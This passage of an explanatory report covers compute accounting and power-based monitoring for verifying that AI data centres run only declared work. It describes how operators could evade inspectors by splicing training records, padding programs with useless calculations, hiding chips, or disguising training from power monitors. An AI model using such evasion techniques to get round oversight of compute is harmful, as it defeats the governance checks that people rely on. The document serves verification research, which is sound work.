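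A more careful operator would arrange for fewer segments to fail. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which the operator joins the records of separate training runs and presents them as one. Each piece is real, perhaps left over from an earlier period, so only the segment at the join fails to reproduce. If one segment in 1,000 is bad, a sample of ten has a 1% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend additional tests that need little compute on every segment, such as checking for sudden jumps in the model's parameters. The inspector can also require the operator to start from verifiably random parameters and use the training data in a verifiably random order, which makes a false history harder to construct.

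An inspector can re-weigh a drum because it still contains the uranium, but a training run's original operations are over, and the inspector can only repeat them. A successful repetition shows how much computing the declared program needs. It does not prove that the operator's chips did all of that computing at the time.

An operator could exploit this by running one program and then submitting a version padded with useless calculations. The inspector's copy would perform those calculations too and confirm the inflated total, so D would be zero. The operator could also declare nearly identical work several times after doing it only once. Duplicates are fairly easy to look for, but Baker and colleagues consider padding the hardest of these tricks to counter. They suggest, among other things, having a compiler or another AI model search the program for calculations that have no effect.

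Even an honestly reported segment may not reproduce exactly, because computers round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The inspector therefore has to allow some deviation, for the same reason that a test of MUF needs an alarm threshold. In the training experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, the variation from random hardware behaviour appeared small compared with the signs of cheating.

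To protect the operator's program and model, the trusted data centre might report only whether each segment passed. That is enough for an item-by-item test, but the inspector needs an operation count for each segment to calculate D. The two sides would have to agree to release those counts.

### A detection floor the size of a whole run

Now let the inspector's estimate of utilisation have a systematic error of 10%, so that a true value of 40% could easily be 36% or 44% on paper. The error affects all 10,000 chips alike. Its standard deviation is therefore 10% of the total, or 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and by the power formula the smallest amount the inspector can detect with 95% probability at a 5% false alarm rate is

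3.29 × 3.1 × 10^24 = 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP

An operator could secretly train a model right at the EU's threshold, and the inspector would barely be able to detect it. The run would use about a third of the data centre's chips for the whole 90 days.

The floor for MUF−D is the same whether only the inspector makes this error or both parties share it, for example because they take the utilisation from the same published figures.

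Re-running more segments hardly helps. Suppose that the inspector's count of operations has a random error of 10% per segment, and that the count has no systematic error:

| Segments re-run | σ from re-running (10^24 FLOP) | σ of MUF−D (10^24 FLOP) | Detectable amount (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 1.02 |

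After the inspector repeats ten segments, almost all the remaining uncertainty is in the utilisation. By repeating more segments, the inspector would learn more about the declared work, but not how many operations the rest of the data centre performed. The inspector could time the repeated segments to estimate utilisation, but 100 chips in a trusted data centre may not run at the same efficiency as 10,000 chips that constantly exchange data.

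A 10% error is probably optimistic for an inspector who knows little about the work. Baker and colleagues give a utilisation range from below 1% to around 90% across all kinds of work, hardware and programming. If the inspector knew only that the chips were training language models, and treated every utilisation from 20% to 60% as equally likely, the standard deviation would still be about 29% of the total. The floor given by the power formula would then be roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly the data centre's full capacity.

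Smaller amounts of compute are much harder to detect. With the 10% error, the inspector would have only a 28% chance of detecting a secret modification that used a third of 10^25 FLOP.

The problem grows with the size of the data centre, as it does with the size of a fuel plant. Erben and colleagues report that xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100 chips in July 2024. Under the same assumptions, that many chips would perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and the floor would be 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold. To detect 10^25 FLOP there, the inspector would have to know the utilisation to within about 1%.

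Dividing the chips among several data centres would lower the floor if the errors were independent. With ten sites of 1,000 chips each and a 10% error at each site, it would fall from 1.02 × 10^25 to about 0.32 × 10^25 FLOP. But sites with the same chips and similar software would probably share most of the error, and an operator could spread a secret run over all of them.

Utilisation also differs from a calibration error because the operator can measure and influence it. In a fuel plant, neither party knows which way a scale is wrong, but a data centre's operator can measure how fast the chips work. If the inspector assumes 40% and the operator knows that the true figure is 44%, the operator can use the extra 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP for something else without being detected. The normal distribution describes the inspector's uncertainty, but the operator can wait until the error is favourable,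 or make it favourable by making the program more efficient.

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. They acknowledge that smaller uses could fall within the margins of error. In the example, the floor corresponds to about 3,300 chips running for three months, so even a violation that is large-scale by their definition could go undetected.

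### Operations that chips repeat

Some apparent discrepancies come from the definition of training compute. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so chips often delete some and recalculate them later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP while the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25.

Both figures can be correct, because the smaller counts each necessary operation once and the larger includes the repetitions. Repeating the entire forward pass once would raise the factor in the parameter formula from six to eight, an increase of a third, so the example must involve more repetition than that.

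If the parties don't agree on which operations count, an honest operator can easily fail the test. Suppose the 40% utilisation in the example includes repeated operations and the chips repeat the whole forward pass. They perform 3.1 × 10^25 operations, but the operator leaves out the repeats and declares 2.3 × 10^25. MUF is then 0.78 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the alarm threshold of 0.51 × 10^25 for a 10% error in utilisation.

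An agreed rule can remove this ambiguity, though it could not remove a measurement error. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the declared figure already excludes calculations repeated to save memory. In a full balance, the inspector would have to exclude them from the total too, or include them on both sides. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how many operations an operator may perform for each necessary one. They note that banning repetition would make training considerably less efficient, while running finished models normally involves no repetition.

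The inspector still has to check how many operations the chips actually repeated. If an operator claims 1.5 operations for every necessary one but the true number is 1.33, a declared run of 10^25 FLOP leaves about 0.17 × 10^25 FLOP that the operator could use for other purposes. The inspector could expose this by counting the operations while re-running a segment, unless the operator has also padded the program.

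### Chips outside the balance

Inspectors can count the chips without measurement error, as they count complete fuel assemblies in a store, and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They can also measure how long the chips are switched on. The chips' peak speed is less certain, especially if the inspectors don't know which number format the operator used.

An exact count of the declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones. About 3,200 hidden chips could perform 10^25 operations in 90 days, and MUF and D would both be zero because neither the chips nor their work would be in the declared balance. The same measures would miss material that a nuclear plant's operator never presents for inspection. Scher and Thiergart propose a remedy similar to the one for nuclear material, which is to register chip factories and document each transfer along the supply chain so that an inspector can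 compare the chips delivered with those declared.

An operator can also combine the two methods. If it did half the secret run on 1,600 hidden chips, only 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP would be missing from the declared data centre, and the inspector's chance of detecting this would fall from about 95% to just under 50%. Baker and colleagues suggest setting lower limits for each part of the inspection, such as half the overall limit. The inspector would then need to know the utilisation of the 10,000 chips to within about 5% instead of 10%.

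Restricting what some of the chips can do may be easier than measuring utilisation so precisely. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, but a finished model can run on far fewer. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any programs.

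If 8,000 of the 10,000 chips were in such groups, only the other 2,000 could take part in a large training run. In 90 days they would perform 0.62 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation and 0.93 × 10^25 at 60%, so they could not complete a run of 10^25 FLOP even if the inspector's estimate were far too low. However, the slow connections could prevent some permitted uses, such as models that work with images or video. Scher and Thiergart also warn that better methods for training across slow connections could make the restriction ineffective.

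## Measuring data-centre power to check declared workloads

A power meter on a data centre's supply can give an inspector evidence of what kind of work the chips are doing, without access to the operator's programs. This would help if an agreement allowed a company to run finished models (inference) but not to train new ones. Two studies from late 2026 compare electrical signals with the declared kind of work, one using simulated power readings for a whole facility and the other using current measured on a single real chip. Neither estimates the number of operations, so their results can't be used in a balance like the one for compute accounting.

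### The rhythm of a training run

Chips that train a large model together repeat the same cycle about once a second. They all calculate, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. Inference usually has no such common rhythm because the mix of user requests keeps changing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could pick up the rhythm. All their power traces are simulated, using the model

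reading = fixed overhead + power of the AI work + meter noise

In the standard case, the meter takes 20 readings a second for five minutes, and its noise has a standard deviation of 4 W. The AI work peaks at about 850 W and the overhead is 250 W. These figures suit a single chip, but only their relative sizes matter. One main workload gets 90% of the peak power, and several small training jobs share the rest. The main workload is inference in an honest facility and a training run at 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second (Hz) in a dishonest one.

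A real run doesn't keep a constant rhythm, because every chip waits for the slowest one, and an overheated chip can slow the whole run for hours. The researchers therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar. It divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies from about 0.3 to 1.7 Hz. For frequency k in frame j, it calculates

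L(k, j) = ln(strength at frequency k / median strength in frame j)

It then looks for the path through the frames, with one frequency k_j in each, that gives the highest score:

V = (1/36) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_{j−1}| ]

The second sum subtracts one point for each step the path takes from one frequency to the next, so a path can follow a slowly drifting rhythm, but one that jumps between random peaks loses too many points to score well. The alarm threshold is about 0.91, the score that 1% of traces from honest facilities exceed. One inference trace scored 0.73.

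The tracker detected all 200 simulated training runs when their rhythm was steady, and 96% when the rhythm drifted with a standard deviation of 1.5 Hz. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% when the drift was 0.4 Hz. The threshold wrongly flagged two of 200 honest traces, which is compatible with a true false alarm rate between about 0.1% and 3.6%.

Meter noise hardly affects these results. In the relevant frequency range, the variance of the power fluctuations from inference is about 10,000 times that of the noise. The timing of the readings matters much more. Detection falls to 33% if the meter takes only one reading a second, and to 32% if it averages each reading over a full second. A one-second average covers a whole cycle of a 1 Hz rhythm, so it barely changes. An inspector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than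 half a second.

The study varied the size of the training run only as a share of the metered load, not in parameters or FLOP. The tracker detected every run at shares from 90% down to 20%. However, the rest of the load in those tests was other training jobs, so the result doesn't show how small a run the tracker could detect among inference. In a separate test, the main run made up half the load and unrelated work the other half. Three other classification rules, which used more features of the signal, all detected the main run.

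### A day of five-minute tests

A false alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window would mean almost three false alarms a day at an honest facility. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into one running test. They compared each window's score with 5,000 simulated honest windows and calculated

p = (1 + number of honest windows that score at least as high) / 5,001

factor = 1 / (2√p)

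The test multiplies the windows' factors together and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. An honest window's factor averages at most about 1, so if the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays at or below about 0.1% however long the inspector watches. A window that scores above all 5,000 honest ones has a factor of 35, so two of these at the start raise an alarm. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days.

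The researchers also simulated operators who tried to hide their training. The most effective method hid 73% of five-minute windows, but the running test still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In real training experiments with a small, 30-million-parameter model, this method needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. Nobody knows whether a large model would need a similar increase.

An alarm shows a regular cycle, but training may not be the cause. The researchers simulated five other loads with a similar cycle, including inference with requests arriving at regular intervals and a chip's own power controller. The three classification rules labelled each of these loads as training at least 97% of the time. At a real facility, a persistent cycle like these could raise the score in every window and cause a false alarm, as a persistent measurement bias could. The inspector would have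 to calibrate the threshold on measurements from that facility.

Another reason to do this is that the researchers designed the model's simulated inference themselves and haven't checked it against real power traces. The training part uses values from published measurements of data centres.

### Comparing a chip's current with a reference

The second study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), uses a real machine. Kimpson clamped a current probe around the auxiliary supply cable of one Nvidia H200, a graphics processor (GPU) that data centres use for AI, and sampled the probe's output almost 200,000 times a second for a total of 23.4 hours. The AI work used a small language model with 168 million parameters.

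Instead of looking for signs of training, this method learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. The declared work consists of reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. Kimpson cut the recordings into windows of five seconds:

| Recordings | Windows | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Development days | 6,474 | Learning the declared work and measuring detection |
| Calibration day | 1,020 | Setting the threshold, with the 340 windows of declared work |
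| Test day | 9,280 | Measuring false alarms and testing continuous monitoring |

For each window, a program calculates 25 features of the signal's shape, such as how its variation is divided among frequencies. An isolation forest algorithm then repeatedly splits the reference windows at random values of these features. A window that can be separated from the others in only a few splits is unusual and gets a high score. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the declared windows from the calibration day scored above it.

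At this setting, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways, although its reference contained no examples of training. On the test day, it flagged only 0.6% of windows in which the chip was generating text and 0.1% of idle ones. These rates are below 5% because the idle recordings happened to be more unusual on the calibration day than on the test day, which raised the threshold. The detection rates come from the development days, so they are less independent than the false alarm rates.

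For continuous monitoring, Kimpson started a new window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. The monitor detected all 188 periods of hidden training on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Most of those hours were idle. The chip generated text for only 0.475 hours, with no false alarms, so the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate during text generation is about 3 / 0.475, or 6.3 an hour. Even at one false alarm per 8.8 hours for each chip, a data centre with 10,000 individually monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need a stricter rule or a way to combine the signals, and Kimpson did not test a probe that covers several chips.

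An alarm means only that the work differs from the declaration. When the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which calls for an investigation.

### Checking the reference

The method depends on a reference that the inspector records on the operator's chips. If the reference leaves out a kind of declared work, the mistake can be obvious. When the reference covered only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time.

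Contaminated reference data is more dangerous because it can prevent detection without raising an alarm. The inspector therefore has to verify the reference data, just as an inspector at a nuclear plant can't accept the operator's stated measurement errors without checking them. Kimpson recommends witnessing the recordings to make sure the chips do only the declared work. The inspector should also run some known training from time to time and check that the monitor flags it. Some of this training has to be hard to distinguish from the declared work, since a faulty monitor may still flag the obvious cases.

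The reference also has to cover several days. In one check, references of about four minutes, each from a single recording, flagged 29% of text generation from other days and 11% from the rest of the same recording. Recording more windows on the same day would not average out this difference, which is like a calibration error that changes between inspections.

Baker and colleagues suggest recording the declared work on the inspector's own hardware. The operator then doesn't control the recording, but the method works only if the same program produces a similar signal on different chips.

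### Classifiers that learn from examples of training

An inspector can also train a classifier on labelled recordings of the current drawn during both training and other work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, trained one on 930 five-second recordings from one H200, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen. Labelling every recording as training would have been right 55% of the time. They sampled the current ten million times a second, but 38,000 samples a second were enough for about 95% accuracy.

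*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses readings the chips report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models, and with over 99% accuracy on a GPU model that was not in its training data. But the operator controls the software that reports these readings, so the result holds only if special hardware protects the readings from tampering.

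The classifier detected 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. If one window in 100 were training, only about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

Both studies also tested disguised training. For the hardest cases absent from the classifier's training data, detection fell to 43–87% in Rahman and Tajdari's study and to 48–88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's, where an additional rule raised it to at least 98%.

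When tested on Kimpson's recordings, a classifier built from Gargiulo and Kulp's data, including their examples of disguised training, labelled as training every window in which his chip was reading prompts. A version built without those examples mislabelled only 2.4% of these windows. An inspector who used the first version would have accused an honest operator, although differences between the two measurement set-ups may have contributed to the errors.

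### From energy to operations

None of these classifiers shows how many operations the chips performed. The tracker subtracts the average power and compares frequencies only within each frame. Kimpson's 25 features ignore the size of the current, so they would stay the same if the current doubled without changing shape. His probe doesn't respond to steady current. These choices help the classifiers recognise the kind of work but discard most of the information about how much was done.

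To compare quantities, the inspector would have to measure the total energy and convert it:

operations = (total energy − overhead energy) / energy per operation

The last figure is hard to know. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on an older Nvidia chip, the A100. With 16-bit numbers, an operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. One kilowatt-hour of computing could therefore correspond to anything from 1.6 × 10^18 to 3.3 × 10^18 operations. Across all the number formats tested, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 25.

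The inspector has to accept any total energy that the declared work could plausibly have needed. If the declared work uses a fraction u of the chip's capacity, the undeclared work that could fit within this energy, also as a fraction of capacity, is at most

u × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b

Here r_high and r_low are the limits for the energy per declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest energy that an undeclared operation could need, and b allows for uncertain overhead. With r_hidden at 0.51 picojoules, b at 0.26 and u at 0.42, this gives

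0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16

This is the worst case, because at higher values of u the chip has too little time left for other work. The result can exceed 1 because it is measured in units of the chip's capacity for 16-bit operations, and the chip can perform 8-bit operations faster.

More information lowers the limit. The last column below applies the same fractions to the data centre with 10,000 chips, which could perform 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at full speed. These figures are only illustrative, because the measurements come from single A100s and the researchers don't offer a formula for a whole facility.

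| What the inspector knows | Limit, as a fraction of capacity | In the data centre (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Also its energy per operation, from re-running it | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Also that hidden work needs as much energy per operation as a typical language model | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| Also the overhead of a chip in use | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

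Only the last two rows would rule out a secret run of 10^25 FLOP, and both depend on an assumption about work that the inspector has never seen. The second row requires the inspector to know the chips' clock speed, which affects the energy per operation. No available method can establish the clock speed reliably, and without it the inspector can lower the limit only to about 1 by re-running the work.

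These limits are worst cases rather than standard deviations, so the power formula doesn't apply to them. A real operator might not be able to reach them, because they assume that everything uncertain is in the operator's favour at once. But in experiments on an A100, Kimpson and colleagues ran undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while using no more energy than an honest run could. They read the energy use from the chip's counter. A meter on the supply cable would also measure the energy used by cooling and lost in power conversion, which would make the overhead more uncertain. Measuring for longer would not help, because the calculation already assumes a perfect meter.
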